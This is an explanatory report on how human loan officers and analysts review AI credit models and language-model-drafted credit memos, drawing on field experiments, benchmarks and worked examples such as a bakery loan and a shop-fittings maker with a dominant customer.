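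The lender also put pressure on its officers by installing a large screen in a meeting room that showed how many loans each of them had approved so far that day. Adjustments were worth 0.70 points less when the officer was behind the usual pace, which was the case for 41% of loans. If the pressure caused the difference, removing it would add about 0.29 points to the average across all loans, more than the officers' entire average contribution of 0.209. But officers may fall behind because the day's files are hard, in which case removing the screen would achieve less.

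The largest figure in the table is for borrowers who also had loans elsewhere, and it is the hardest to interpret. The April draft treats it as a sign of algorithm aversion. The AI system is good at analysing complicated debts, and the officers' software flags these borrowers, so an officer who still makes large changes is presumably ignoring good advice. But the December draft treated having loans elsewhere as a sign that an application was complex.

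There may be a simpler explanation, since borrowers with several loans are probably more likely to default. If officers double everyone's loan, the calculation will show larger losses for whichever group defaults more, even if the officers treat both groups alike. Chen and colleagues argue that they have dealt with this by comparing two versions of the same loan. That holds the borrower fixed, but a default still causes a bigger loss on the larger version.

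Asking for documents that the AI system has already processed is a more direct sign of distrust, but it had a smaller effect, which was no longer clear once the researchers accounted for the other features. Asking can also be justified. The bakery's analyst found the insurance payment by going back to bank statements that the software had already read.

Tiredness had small effects. Officers' adjustments were slightly worse around public holidays and during the hours when they approved the most loans, 10 to 11 in the morning and 4 to 5 in the afternoon. Officers at the American credit union also made poorer use of soft information on busy days and near holidays.

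Together, the twelve features explain only about 3% of the variation in the officers' contributions. A manager could use them to improve working conditions, but not to identify which adjustments will lose money.

### After the lender began to count defaults

Until mid-2024, the lender had no formal way of evaluating its officers. It paid them a salary and a bonus without explicitly considering how their loans turned out. From 1 July, it evaluated each officer by giving equal weight to the number of loans the officer approved and the default rate on the officer's approvals over the previous 12 months.

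The penalty for a shared home province then fell from 1.57 points to 0.31, and the one for remote areas from 0.88 to 0.20. This suggests favouritism had caused much of the penalty for a shared home province. Officers who lacked information about these borrowers would still have lacked it in July, but officers who had been doing favours now had a reason to stop. In remote areas, the lender expected officers to visit the customer officers and check that they weren't misrepresenting applicants. Officers may have done this more carefully once bad loans counted against them.

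Comments about family support and business prospects became more valuable in the second half of the year. An officer evaluated on defaults has more reason to ask whether the borrower's family would really help.

The harmful effect of falling behind colleagues grew from 0.60 points to 0.94. The number of approvals still counted for half of the evaluation, so an officer who was behind had to worry about both quantity and quality. Tiredness and distrust of the AI system were also associated with larger losses than before. Chen and colleagues think that officers found the work more taxing and relied less on the system's advice once they had to attend to quality. More careful officers can therefore still make worse adjustments if they use the extra care to redo work that the model does better.

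The new evaluation may not have caused all of these changes. It began for every officer at the same time, so there is no comparison group. The lender also separated its lending department from its sales department at about the same time, which would have reduced the pressure to approve loans. The study includes only loans that had ended when the researchers collected the data. Loans made later in the year had less time to end, so short loans and loans repaid early are overrepresented among them. The study includes 11,375 loans from the first half of the year and 7,115 from the second.

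### Why people helped in some cases and not in others

The officers in Liu's study were bad at weighing dozens of figures but good at finding out what the figures left out. Comparing the overall performance of officers and the model combines both skills in one result, so a lender that looks only at which did better will discard the officers' useful knowledge along with their poor arithmetic. When officers start from the model's recommendation, as in China and at Credit2B, much of the arithmetic is already done, but they can still make the result worse by changing the recommendation without good reason.

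Borrowers can also be hard to assess for different reasons. A car buyer with an irregular income and several debts may be hard to assess because there are many numbers to combine, and the algorithm in the car-lending experiment handled complexity better than people did. A private firm that publishes nothing is hard to assess because the numbers are missing, but a supplier who talks to its owner every week can provide some of the missing information. A person seems to be more useful when a file has too little information than when it has too much, so a lender should check which problem a "complex" file has before sending it to an analyst.

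Information helps only if the person who has it wants to make a good loan. Chen and colleagues write that the underwriters in the car-lending experiment had an incentive to underprice loans to win business. Jansen and colleagues found that the algorithm's advantage was larger at the cutoffs where such conflicts were more likely. The Chinese officers had a screen that ranked them by approvals. Credit staff at a supplier also want the sale, but their company earns the profit on it and bears the loss if the customer doesn't pay. The extra risk they took on for contested customers may therefore have been in their employer's interest. That is harder to argue for a loan that an officer approves to catch up with a colleague.

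This account fits the results, but none of the studies tested it directly. The lenders also differed in country, loan size, quality of model and year, and any of these could explain part of the contrast. A lender could learn more by changing one thing at a time. The Chinese lender could hold its half-hour interview for a random half of applicants and have officers decide the others from the AI system's report alone. Comparing the officers' adjustments in the two groups would show how much the interview improves them, and the lender could stop holding it if the adjustments were just as good without it.

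## How the form of review changes its results

Besides the interview, a lender can redesign how much of the file the analyst sees, whether the model's recommendation comes with reasons, and whether she gets an exact probability of default or only a band. It can also hide the model's output until she has written down her own view. Researchers have varied these choices in experiments, several of them with working loan officers.

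### The file and the model's reasons

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The four conditions varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. Evaluators and the algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone, but the size of the gain varied across the conditions.

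Lu described the experiment in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. The algorithm was highly accurate, so an evaluator was usually right to follow it. The gain came from the few files in which the algorithm was wrong and the evaluator corrected it. Evaluators who saw the rationale chose better when to disagree, though they did not disagree much more often.

Evaluators were much more likely to override a recommendation when the factors behind it seemed to contradict each other, and these were the overrides that tended to improve the decision. In the bakery's case, the model's explanation might list rising sales as the main reason for a low PD and a nearly full overdraft as the main reason for a higher one. This mismatch gives the analyst a reason to check where the sales figure came from, even though growing firms sometimes run short of cash, and she would find the insurance payment.

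Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators also disagreed more when their way of deciding differed from the algorithm's, but *The Power of Disagreement* reports that this difference did not improve the results. An analyst who simply has her own theory about bakeries may override the model more often without being right more often. A lender that tells its staff to be sceptical of the model could get more overrides of this kind.

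The researchers decided who saw the rationale, but they presumably didn't decide which files had contradictions. An algorithm may well be wrong more often when its main factors point in opposite directions. If so, evaluators did better on those files partly because there were more errors to find. The finding would still be useful to a lender, since software could flag such files for the analyst.

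According to Lu, the overrides reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing bad approvals. On the bakery's original terms, one extra bad approval would cancel the profit from fifteen corrected rejections, and an experiment can easily miss an increase that small. A lender with similar margins would want to know how many extra defaults there were before copying the design.

Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that evaluators needed both a large amount of information and explanations to improve on the machine's decisions, and that either one alone did not help. In a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company, they varied the amount of information, the availability of explanations and whether a person took part. When evaluators had both, the default rate was significantly lower than when the machine decided alone, and gender gaps shrank.

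*1 + 1 > 2?* attributes the improvement to "active rethinking". Evaluators connected a factor new to them with others they had overlooked, and some of these connections exposed the machine's mistakes. If an explanation mentions a jump in the bakery's March receipts, an analyst who has the statements can look up that month's deposits. Without the explanation, she would face a year of statements, with hundreds of lines and no particular reason to focus on March. The officers in Liu's study already left most of the useful facts unused, so more data alone would probably not have helped them.

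In one experiment, evaluators mainly helped by approving good borrowers the algorithm would have rejected, while in the other they reduced defaults. The algorithms may have been making different kinds of mistake. Lu and Zhang worked on both papers, so where the papers agree, the confirmation is weaker than if a separate team had found the same result.

Lu and Zhang also suggest leaving borderline cases to the machine and giving people the files whose features form no consistent pattern. Many consumer lenders do the opposite and send an analyst the files near the cutoff. The suggestion is reasonable because, if the PD is accurate, a loan at the cutoff has an expected profit of about zero, so the lender loses little on average whichever way it decides. But if the facts in a file don't fit together, the PD itself may be badly wrong.

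### Explanations that persuade people of wrong answers

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) found a less welcome effect of explanations. In the experiment, 306 people judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Each participant first decided alone, then saw an AI system's prediction and could change the answer. Some could explore the reasons for the prediction on a dashboard, and others could ask a conversational assistant about them. The explanations covered which facts had counted most and the smallest change to the application that would reverse the prediction. Participants could also alter a figure, such as the applicant's income, and see how the prediction responded.

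People who used the assistant understood the system somewhat better, and trusted it more, than people who used the dashboard. Both groups clearly over-relied on the system, following its advice when they should not have. Over-reliance was worse when a large language model powered the conversation. According to He and colleagues, the explanations may have created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do.

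The task was much simpler than reviewing a real credit file. It used a public dataset with eleven features for each applicant, including income, loan amount and whether the applicant had a credit history. The researchers chose the task partly because laypeople can do it. Participants saw only those eleven features, so they could not open a bank statement or phone an employer to test an explanation. They were in a similar position to the microloan evaluators who had explanations but little information, and who added nothing. An analyst who can check an explanation against the documents may do better, but the experiment did not test this.

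A lender can test whether the model's explanations help its analysts by leaving them off a random share of files. Suppose the analysts correct 24 of 60 model errors without explanations and 15 of 60 with them. The explanations are then making the review worse, even if the analysts say they understand the model better.

Explanations can also push an analyst towards overriding the model when she should not. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024) starts from the observation that people read causes into predictions. An analyst who believes that a long trading history makes a firm safer may conclude from the model's output that the model is based on a different theory. An explanation makes this conflict more obvious. In the paper's field experiment, explanations made such conflicts worse and affected the quality of people's decisions.

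When the model's reasons conflict with the analyst's expectations, the model may be right. Among firms with as much debt as the bakery, the older ones might default more often because they have had longer to pay the debt down and haven't. An analyst who expects older firms to be safer could take this for a mistake and override the model. She has better grounds for an override if the model's reasons contradict each other or a document in the file than if they only contradict her beliefs about bakeries.

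### An exact score or a band

A lender can also choose how precisely to show the score. Many American mortgage lenders use automated systems from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from them. These systems return categories such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible". Economists use the term "coarsening" for replacing an exact figure with a few bands. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, worked out where the boundary between bands should go and tested the answer on loan specialists.

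Hiding detail can help because people often use an exact score badly. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen. *Discretion in the Loop* cites work by Balakrishnan and others, who found that people tend to blend their own estimate with the algorithm's, so they rely on the algorithm too much when they have information it lacks and too little when they don't.

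Suppose an analyst knows nothing about the bakery that the model doesn't, but the lawsuit makes her uneasy. She would approve the loan at a PD of 1% but refuse it at 5%. The lender would like her to approve it in both cases, because on the original terms it still expects to earn $3,000 at a PD of 5%. If the screen shows only the band "below 6.25%", she can't tell the two cases apart. She may then approve the 5% loan, because the PD could be much lower as far as she knows, but she may also refuse the 1% loan, which would cost the lender an expected $12,600. The band is worth using only if the lender gains more from the loans it leads her to approve than it loses from the loans it leads her to refuse.

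Dreyfuss and Hoong recommend putting the boundary where a lender that relied on the model alone would stop lending, which for the bakery loan is a PD of 6.25%. In general, if a good loan earns G and a bad one loses L, the boundary is the PD at which the expected gain equals the expected loss:

(1 − PD) × G = PD × L, so PD = G ÷ (G + L)

Moving the boundary changes the recommendation for files that lie between the old boundary and the new one. It also changes how willing analysts are to follow the recommendation, since a borrower who clears a stricter boundary has a stronger endorsement. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that their boundary is close to the best single one under two main conditions. Small shifts in the boundary must have little effect on whether analysts follow the recommendation, and the files on which they follow it must be fairly typical of all files. The proof only compares boundaries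 with each other, so they ran an experiment to test whether a band beats the exact score.

An experiment in October and November 2024 recruited 149 loan specialists in the United States with an average of 12 years of experience. Each judged 50 real applications to the lender Home Credit, ten under each of five conditions, and earned ten cents for every correct decision. Because correct approvals and correct refusals earned the same reward, the recommended boundary between approval and refusal was a 50% chance of repayment. Boundaries of 30% and 70% served as comparisons.

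| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The model's exact chance of repayment | 70% |
| Whether it was above or below 30% | 69% |
| Whether it was above or below 50% | 74% |
| Whether it was above or below 70% | 67% |

Specialists did best with the recommended boundary, and its lead over each of the other conditions is unlikely to be due to chance. With it, they took 42.6 seconds on average to decide, about three seconds less than with the exact score. The exact score gave them no clear advantage over no AI help.

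However, about 66% of the applicants repaid, so a specialist could have scored 66% by approving everybody. The model alone would have scored 82%, higher than the specialists did in any condition. They saw a handful of facts, such as income, time in the current job and outside credit scores, and the model had all of these and more. Without any information the model lacked, they could only match it or do worse. The band helped because it got them to follow the model more often. That is useful to a lender that must have a person make the decision, but the result is a poor guide to cases where the analyst knows something the model doesn't, for example from visiting the applicant's business.

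An analyst with her own information may need the model's exact PD. Suppose she learns something that doubles the odds of default, after allowing for what the score already reflects. A PD of 2% then rises to 3.9% and the loan is still worth making, but a PD of 5% rises to 9.5% and she should refuse the loan. A screen that shows "below 6.25%" in both cases hides the number her decision depends on. Dreyfuss and Hoong themselves show that full disclosure is best for someone who combines the evidence correctly. They were planning experiments in which people have private information, for example from interviews.

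The gain in accuracy may also overstate the gain in profit. The recommended boundary worked mainly by getting specialists to approve good applicants they would otherwise have refused. In the experiment, each of these approvals counted as much as an avoided default, but on the bakery's terms it is worth one-fifteenth as much. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested coarser AI predictions on online participants who were checking facts and, according to Dreyfuss and Hoong, found no benefit over showing the full prediction.

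Specialists also responded differently to the same screen. Compared with no AI help, the recommended boundary raised men's accuracy by 9.5 percentage points and women's by 2.6, although both started at about the same level. Less experienced specialists gained more than veterans, which closed about half of the gap between them. Given a choice at the end, 69 specialists wanted the exact score, 45 wanted a yes-or-no message and 35 wanted no AI at all. When asked where they would put the boundary, many chose above 50%, which would have turned away applicants who were more likely than not to repay.

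A lender could set a different boundary for each analyst. Dreyfuss and Hoong used a statistical model of the specialists' past decisions to predict that this would add another 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, with 45% of specialists moving to the 30% or 70% boundary. They have registered a follow-up experiment, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025), to test personalised signals on loan officers.

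Other theories put the bands elsewhere because they start from a different problem. In *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, Yang (2025) considers a reviewer for whom even opening a file takes effort. The best advice then depends on the points at which a review becomes worth that effort, and it can group borrowers from both sides of the lending cutoff. For the bakery loan, the lender might use a "review" band from 5% to 8%, with plain approval below it and refusal above. McLaughlin and Spiess, whose work Dreyfuss and Hoong discuss, assume that people face an extra penalty for mistakes they make when they go against the machine's advice. In their model, it can be better to give a plain recommendation in clear cases and only the score in uncertain ones.

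### Recording a view before seeing the score

The lender can withhold the model's output until the analyst has recorded her own PD. Suppose she would put the bakery at 10% from the file alone, but she sees the model's 4% first, moves most of the way towards it and writes down 6%. Her manager wants to use both opinions, so he averages the two figures and gets 5%, and the lender makes the loan. In effect, the model's figure has received five-sixths of the weight and her original 10% one-sixth. If she had written down 10% before seeing the score, the average would have been 7% and the lender would have refused.

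Averaging is a crude way to combine two estimates, and the right answer depends on why she thought 10%. But the manager can only ask about the gap if he knows how big it was. A difference of two points looks like ordinary caution, while a difference of six suggests she has found something or made a mistake. The override log described earlier has her enter a PD before the score appears partly for this reason.

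There is less evidence that recording a view first improves the decision itself. Dreyfuss and Hoong randomly varied the order, showing specialists the application before the AI signal in 90% of cases and the signal first in 10%. Separately, they asked for an estimate before the second piece of information in 90% of cases and only at the end in the rest. Neither the order nor the timing of the estimate systematically changed decisions or final estimates. But only about 600 of the AI-assisted decisions began with the signal, and chance alone can move accuracy in a group that size by nearly four percentage points in either direction. The specialists also had no independent information that seeing the signal first could have led them to neglect.

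Participants in the experiment by He and colleagues over-relied on the AI system's prediction even though they had committed to an answer before seeing it. He and colleagues cite other experiments that did reduce over-reliance. One, by Buçinca and others, used a design that forced people to think harder about the advice and its explanation. Another, by Chiang and Yin, used a tutorial that showed people where the AI system went wrong.

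The main cost is the analyst's time, because she has to read the file closely enough to form an estimate even when the score would have shown that it was an easy one. If this takes 20 minutes and her time costs $60 an hour, it adds $20 per loan. That is trivial compared with the $5,400 that the lender expects to earn on the bakery loan at a PD of 4%, but it is more than a third of the $54 expected profit on a $5,000 consumer loan with the same risk and margin. The lender could ask for a first estimate on one consumer file in ten, which lowers the average cost to $2 a loan. That is enough to measure how the score influences its analysts, but it preserves their independent view only on the sampled files.

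Hiding everything from the analyst can also weaken the review, because without prompts she may never ask about the lawsuit. The officers in Liu's study gathered more soft information after they saw a striking figure in the accounts, and the microloan evaluators did better when an explanation prompted them to go back to the file. The lender can avoid much of this problem if its software flags from the start facts such as the lawsuit, the odd deposit and the overdraft close to its limit, but withholds the PD, the recommendation and the model's reasons until she has entered her estimate. The flagged facts will still influence her, since the software's designers chose which ones to flag. After the reasons appear, she needs time to go back to the documents before she settles on a final PD.

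## Checking a credit memo drafted by a language model

An analyst rarely has time to check everything in a drafted memo with equal care. Knowing how the software builds the memo helps, because each step tends to produce its own kind of error.

### From the accounts to the draft

The software first copies figures from the borrower's accounts into the lender's standard template, which bankers call spreading. It may misread a figure, for instance by dropping the brackets that mark a loss. Simple arithmetic catches most of these mistakes, since assets must equal liabilities plus equity, and last year's closing cash must equal this year's opening cash. But arithmetic won't catch figures from the wrong period or the wrong company, because last year's accounts and the parent company's accounts also balance. The analyst has to check that each source page has the right dates and names the borrower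 on the application.

Bank statements are harder, because the software also has to decide what each payment was for. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu et al., 2026) tested seven language models on 188 questions about mortgage applicants, using invented bank statements modelled on 300 real ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.8% on a measure that gives partial credit for incomplete lists. When asked to list certain transactions, such as large deposits, it included at least one wrong transaction in 37% of its answers but left none out. In 12 of the 36 wrong answers the researchers examined, it mistook one kind of payment for another. In 10, it accepted figures that didn't match, such as rent payments that came to more than the rent on the application.

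These errors were mostly consistent. Each question and answer had two sets of documents, and Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get the second wrong when it got the first wrong as when it got the first right. Running the software again is therefore a poor check. An analyst who finds an error in one file should look for the same error in others.

One consistent error could also lead to unfair treatment. When asked which deposits might come from abroad, the seven models picked out 74% of those from people or companies with non-English names and 16% of those from people or companies with English names, although only the name differed. A lender that acted on these answers would ask customers with non-English names for extra documents more often.

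To write the memo, the software has to find the relevant passages in documents that may run to hundreds of pages. It commonly cuts the documents into short pieces and gives the language model only those that best match a query. *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation* (Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2025) describes giving analysts a tool that sent the model 20 pieces of 2,000 characters each, or about a dozen pages. If the query is about "financial risks", a covenant on page 140 of an agreement with another lender may not be among the 20, in which case the memo will omit it. The analyst should ask the borrower for every loan agreement and amendment, and read the covenants herself.

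A model can also misread an agreement even when it has the right pages. Vals AI's *CorpFin* (2026) test has 858 questions about 43 credit agreements, the contracts between large companies and their lenders. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73%. Vals AI then retired the test because scores had levelled off. Some questions call for an opinion, such as whether an agreement defines earnings in an unusual way, so not every lost point is a clear mistake.

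Next, the software computes ratios. The arithmetic is usually right if ordinary code does it, but the inputs may be too favourable to the borrower. Lenders often compare a firm's debt with its EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). Borrowers tend to add back costs they describe as one-off. A firm with $3.6 million of debt and $1 million of EBITDA owes 3.6 times its earnings, but if the software accepts a $200,000 add-back for moving premises, the ratio falls to 3. The analyst can check whether similar costs appear in earlier years. If the firm has had "one-off" costs three years running, she should not add them back.

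This kind of work is difficult for language models. Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) tests them on questions about listed companies' filings and gives zero to any answer that misses an essential fact. On 29 October 2026 the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 65.4% overall. The best score was 60.5% on adjustments to reported figures, which include add-backs, and 81.8% on general calculations.

### Sentences without support

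A language model writing the narrative may add a claim that nothing in the file supports. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (Gibert, Despujols and Rochet, 2026) describes a system for drafting bank presentations, including credit reviews, that tries to keep out unsupported numbers. Before any writing starts, ordinary software builds a register of facts, each with its value, unit and period, and a source or formula where there is one. The register also lists by name, as gaps, information that the bank holds but the system lacks. The text can use only numbers from the register.

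In the paper's invented example, the register lists a firm's net debt as 2.99 times its earnings, so the system rejects a sentence that gives the ratio as "about 3.0". It also rejects a title stating that the ratio fell, because it had risen from 2.53. But if the software misreads a figure in the accounts, the wrong figure enters the register and passes the check. A sentence such as "management has responded well to higher costs" has no number to compare with the register, so the analyst needs to open the page it cites and check that it supports the claim. If no cited page supports the claim, she should find evidence or delete the sentence.

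If a lender has a second language model check the memo, the result may depend on which model it uses. Gibert and colleagues had several models grade 17 documents from their system. The models generally preferred these to documents that the system's language model had written from a short prompt. But three of them rated 9 or 10 of the 17 as ready to send to a client unchanged, while three others rated none as ready. One model's average score for an earlier version of the documents fell by 13 points out of 100 when the researchers repeated the grading five days later, and they couldn't identify the cause. No bankers scored the documents, so the study can't show which model's grades were right.

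### The proposed rating

The last step is to propose a rating. A confident tone can hide thin evidence at this point, because a language model can write "experienced management team" as smoothly from one line on a company's website as from five years of board minutes. The analyst can test the main judgments by writing the evidence beside each one. If the only evidence of good management is the website, she knows to ask about management.

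How well a report reads is a poor guide to its accuracy. AllMind AI's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a software supplier's summary of benchmark tests, describes one in which Gemini wrote the highest-rated of the AI reports. Only 69.6% of Gemini's claims were factual, compared with 86.0% for OpenAI's system.

An analyst can counter a one-sided draft by having the software argue both sides, because a written case against the loan gives the analyst specific points to check. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Debate Improves Corporate Credit Reasoning in Financial AI*, set up six copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in two teams that debated whether a company could repay. Another copy then turned the debate into a report. Five credit professionals compared these reports with ones from a single copy, for three South Korean companies, and rated the debate reports higher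 for explanation and practical use. However, the ratings measured how useful the reports seemed, and the study didn't track whether the companies repaid.

The lender should also know where the probability of default in a memo comes from. *Comparing Credit Risk Estimates in the Gen-AI Era* (Lavecchia, Fadanelli and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o against logistic regression on 1,000 old German loan applications, with 300 held out for evaluation. The results imply that, given one high-risk and one low-risk borrower, logistic regression ranked the pair correctly about 80% of the time, and the best of eight versions of GPT-4o about 74%. When GPT-4o received the most similar past borrowers as examples, it did worse than a simple average of those borrowers' outcomes.

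The researchers work for CRIF, which supplies credit data, and newer models may do better. Still, a lender that already has a fitted scoring model has little reason to take its PD from a language model. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, ChatGPT's versions of loan officers' notes helped a separate model predict default, which suggests that language models may be more useful for reading the file than for scoring the borrower.

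*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes an academic prototype that separately presents to a human reviewer the fitted model's probability of default (PD), the reasons for it and the relevant passages of lending policy. Its search ranked the right policy section first for 26 of 28 test questions. The prototype has not yet been shown to help people make better loans.

### A correct memo with a missing customer

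A hypothetical maker of shop fittings has sales of $12 million and EBITDA of $1.8 million, and wants to borrow $2 million. With the new loan, its debt would be $4.5 million, or 2.5 times EBITDA, and its debt payments would be $1.2 million a year, which EBITDA covers 1.5 times. The draft memo gives all of these figures correctly and links each to its source. It states that the firm "serves customers in retail, hospitality and healthcare" and recommends approval. The scoring model estimates a 3% probability of default.

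Note 17 to the accounts discloses that one supermarket chain bought 42% of the firm's output last year, but the memo doesn't mention it. The memo's sentence about customers is true, since the firm has some in all three industries. An analyst could trace every statement in the memo to its source without finding a mistake.

If the chain stopped buying, the firm would lose about $5 million of sales. Its EBITDA would fall to about $540,000, assuming it loses 25 cents for each dollar of lost sales after cutting spending on materials and overtime. That is less than half of what it owes its lenders each year.

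The analyst calls the owner and learns that the chain's contract comes up for renewal in the spring. She puts the chance of losing it at 20%, and the PD at 30% if that happens and 3% if it doesn't:

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 3% = 8.4%

This may be a little high, because the model's 3% already reflects some similar firms with one dominant customer. But it is well above the bakery loan's break-even PD of 6.25%. On the bakery's original terms, the lender would expect to lose about $20,600 in the first year instead of earning $31,200. The analyst could recommend that the lender release the money only once the chain has renewed.

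### Looking for what is missing

An analyst can check a false statement against the file, but to find an omission she has to think of the missing question herself. A second language model is unlikely to do this for her. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested whether language models could correct answer lists with two wrong entries added or two right ones removed. The models caught 71% to 86% of the wrong entries but only 10% to 15% of the missing ones. A lender that has one model check another's memo may therefore catch most false statements and still miss important omissions.

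It is less clear that people are worse at finding omissions than errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and others in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted mistakes. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the factual errors. But a message to a patient is short, and a physician knows roughly what it should cover. An analyst with 200 pages of documents may find omissions harder to catch.

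Reviewers may also disagree about what a draft should have included. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes software that lists possible omissions from AI-drafted hospital summaries. Two clinicians each reviewed ten possible omissions for each of 25 summaries. On average, 5.6 of the ten were meaningful omissions according to at least one clinician, but only 2.8 were according to both. A lender can avoid some of this disagreement by deciding in advance what every memo must contain.

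Software can search for omissions by listing the important facts in the source documents and checking whether each one appears in the draft. According to *One note in three* (2026), a method of this kind caught 24.6% of clinical notes with a known omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. Suppose 30 of a lender's 100 memos omit something important. At those rates, the software would flag about 7 of the 30 and 2 of the other 70. Of the 91 it passed, about 23, or one in four, would still have an omission. A flag would be worth following up, but a memo without one would be only slightly less likely than average to have an omission. The rates might be quite different for credit memos.

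A fixed list of questions is probably more useful. How much of its sales does the firm make to its largest customer? What do its other lenders forbid? Has it guaranteed anyone else's debts? Did anything important happen after the year end? The software has to answer each question with a page number or "not found", so the analyst can see what is missing and look for it in the accounts herself. In *MortarBench*, where the models answered specific questions, the better ones seldom left out a transaction and more often included a wrong one. A wrong entry is easier to fix than an omission because the analyst can see it and look it up.

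No list will cover everything, so when the borrower is a small firm, the analyst can read the notes to the accounts before she opens the draft and write down the few facts that matter most. She will then notice if the memo omits one of them. This doesn't protect her against forged accounts, which need checking against outside records.

### Time saved and accuracy gained

Suppliers of drafting tools mostly advertise speed. According to the company's *Digital innovation in credit analysis at a major European bank*, Moody's tool produced first drafts in under 15 minutes instead of the usual two weeks. The bank had been paying an outside firm to write its memos, so the two weeks probably included a lot of waiting. The 15 minutes don't include the analyst's review. Moody's also claims that the tool leads to better decisions but gives no measure of the improvement.

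S&P Global's *A Bank Uses AI Backed by Trusted Data* (2026) claims that a bank could save hours of work without losing quality, but it again gives no data on loans. It also claims that the tool "minimizes the need to manually validate information". Links to sources make checking faster, but they wouldn't have led anyone to note 17.

The time savings are plausible. The debate system that Lee and colleagues built took 92 seconds per company, compared with about 1,900 seconds for a person, although the human figure came from a survey rather than direct timing.

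Botti and colleagues, most of whom work at the US Federal Reserve, measured accuracy as well as time. Three financial analysts answered questions about large European banks from the banks' public documents. They used only the documents for some questions, and for the others they had to accept the first answer from an AI tool that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. At least two weeks later, they returned to the AI questions and could ask the tool further questions or open the documents. The researchers compared the answers with those of an earlier team that had spent much longer on the work.

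| | Score on a subject quiz | Score on an AI quiz | Correct with documents only | Correct with first AI answer | Correct with AI and follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 69% | 52% | 49% | 53% | 60% |
| Analyst B | 69% | 83% | 33% | 68% | 75% |
| Analyst C | 88% | 22% | 73% | 60% | 67% |
| All three | | | 53% | 59% | 66% |

The analysts averaged 4 minutes a question with only the documents, 0.3 minutes with the first AI answer and 1.2 minutes with follow-up. Following up added less than a minute, and they were still much faster than without the tool. Only the improvement with follow-up was clearly more than chance, and it may partly reflect practice, since the analysts had seen those questions before.

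Analyst C knew the subject best and did worse with the tool, but chance could explain the drop, since there were only about 50 answers in each condition. Even with follow-up, the three analysts got only 41% of the most complex questions right. A lender that tests a drafting tool should therefore look separately at the results for its strongest analysts and its hardest files, because the overall average could hide a decline in both.

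### A trial with 200 loan officers

None of these studies shows whether a lender makes better loans with a language model's help. A registered trial at a commercial bank may provide some evidence. In *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, Su (2025) plans to train general AI models on the bank's past loans and give the resulting assistant to 100 of 200 loan officers, chosen by whether their staff number is odd. Fifty will get one version and fifty another, while the other 100 officers will work without it. Su expects about 5,000 applications and will compare how many loans each group approves and how those loans perform.

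Under the plan, officers have the assistant from September 2025 to September 2026, and the trial ends on 30 September 2027, when the last loans will have had about a year to default. The registry entry lists the trial as ongoing and gives no results.

The trial may be too small to detect a modest benefit. Suppose each half of the officers approves 2,000 loans and 4% default. Chance alone could make the two default rates differ by about 1.2 percentage points. The researchers could easily miss a cut in defaults from 4% to 3%, even though it would be worth about $2,400 on each loan like the bakery's. The researchers will also have to allow for any difference in approval rates between the groups.

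The researchers also plan to record each officer's assessment, the assistant's assessment and the final action. The registration doesn't specify whether officers give their assessment before they see the assistant's. If they do, the researchers can count how often the assistant corrected an officer's mistake and how often it led an officer to abandon a sound judgment.

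## Why light review misses errors

An analyst with a long queue may read the first-pass assessment, find nothing odd and sign it without looking at the evidence. This light review misses errors that she would probably find if she started from the borrower's documents.

### The pull of the number on the screen

People who see a number before they make an estimate tend to end up close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. If someone has already made a first estimate, researchers can measure the pull as the weight of advice:

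weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If an analyst first puts the bakery's PD at 10%, then sees the model's 4% and settles on 6%, she has given the model's figure a weight of two-thirds. A weight of 0 means she ignored the model's figure, and 1 means she adopted it.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate in view. They were more accurate overall with the system's help. Its estimates influenced their final answers nearly as much as their own first estimates did, and more when they were short of time. In about 7% of cases, an expert abandoned a correct answer for the system's wrong one. These errors were no more common under time pressure, but they were larger.

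An analyst can reasonably give a model's estimate half the weight if it is about as accurate as her own and independent of it. In light review, though, she doesn't make her own estimate before seeing the model's. She only checks whether a PD of 4% looks plausible for a bakery. A PD of 7% would have looked plausible too, but on the original terms the lender should make the loan if the PD is 4% and refuse it if the PD is 7%.

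### Accepting what is wrong and overlooking what is absent

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, or to overlook what it omits. An analyst makes an error of commission if she accepts the bakery's insurance payment as sales, and an error of omission if she reads the memo on the shop-fittings maker and never asks about its largest customer.

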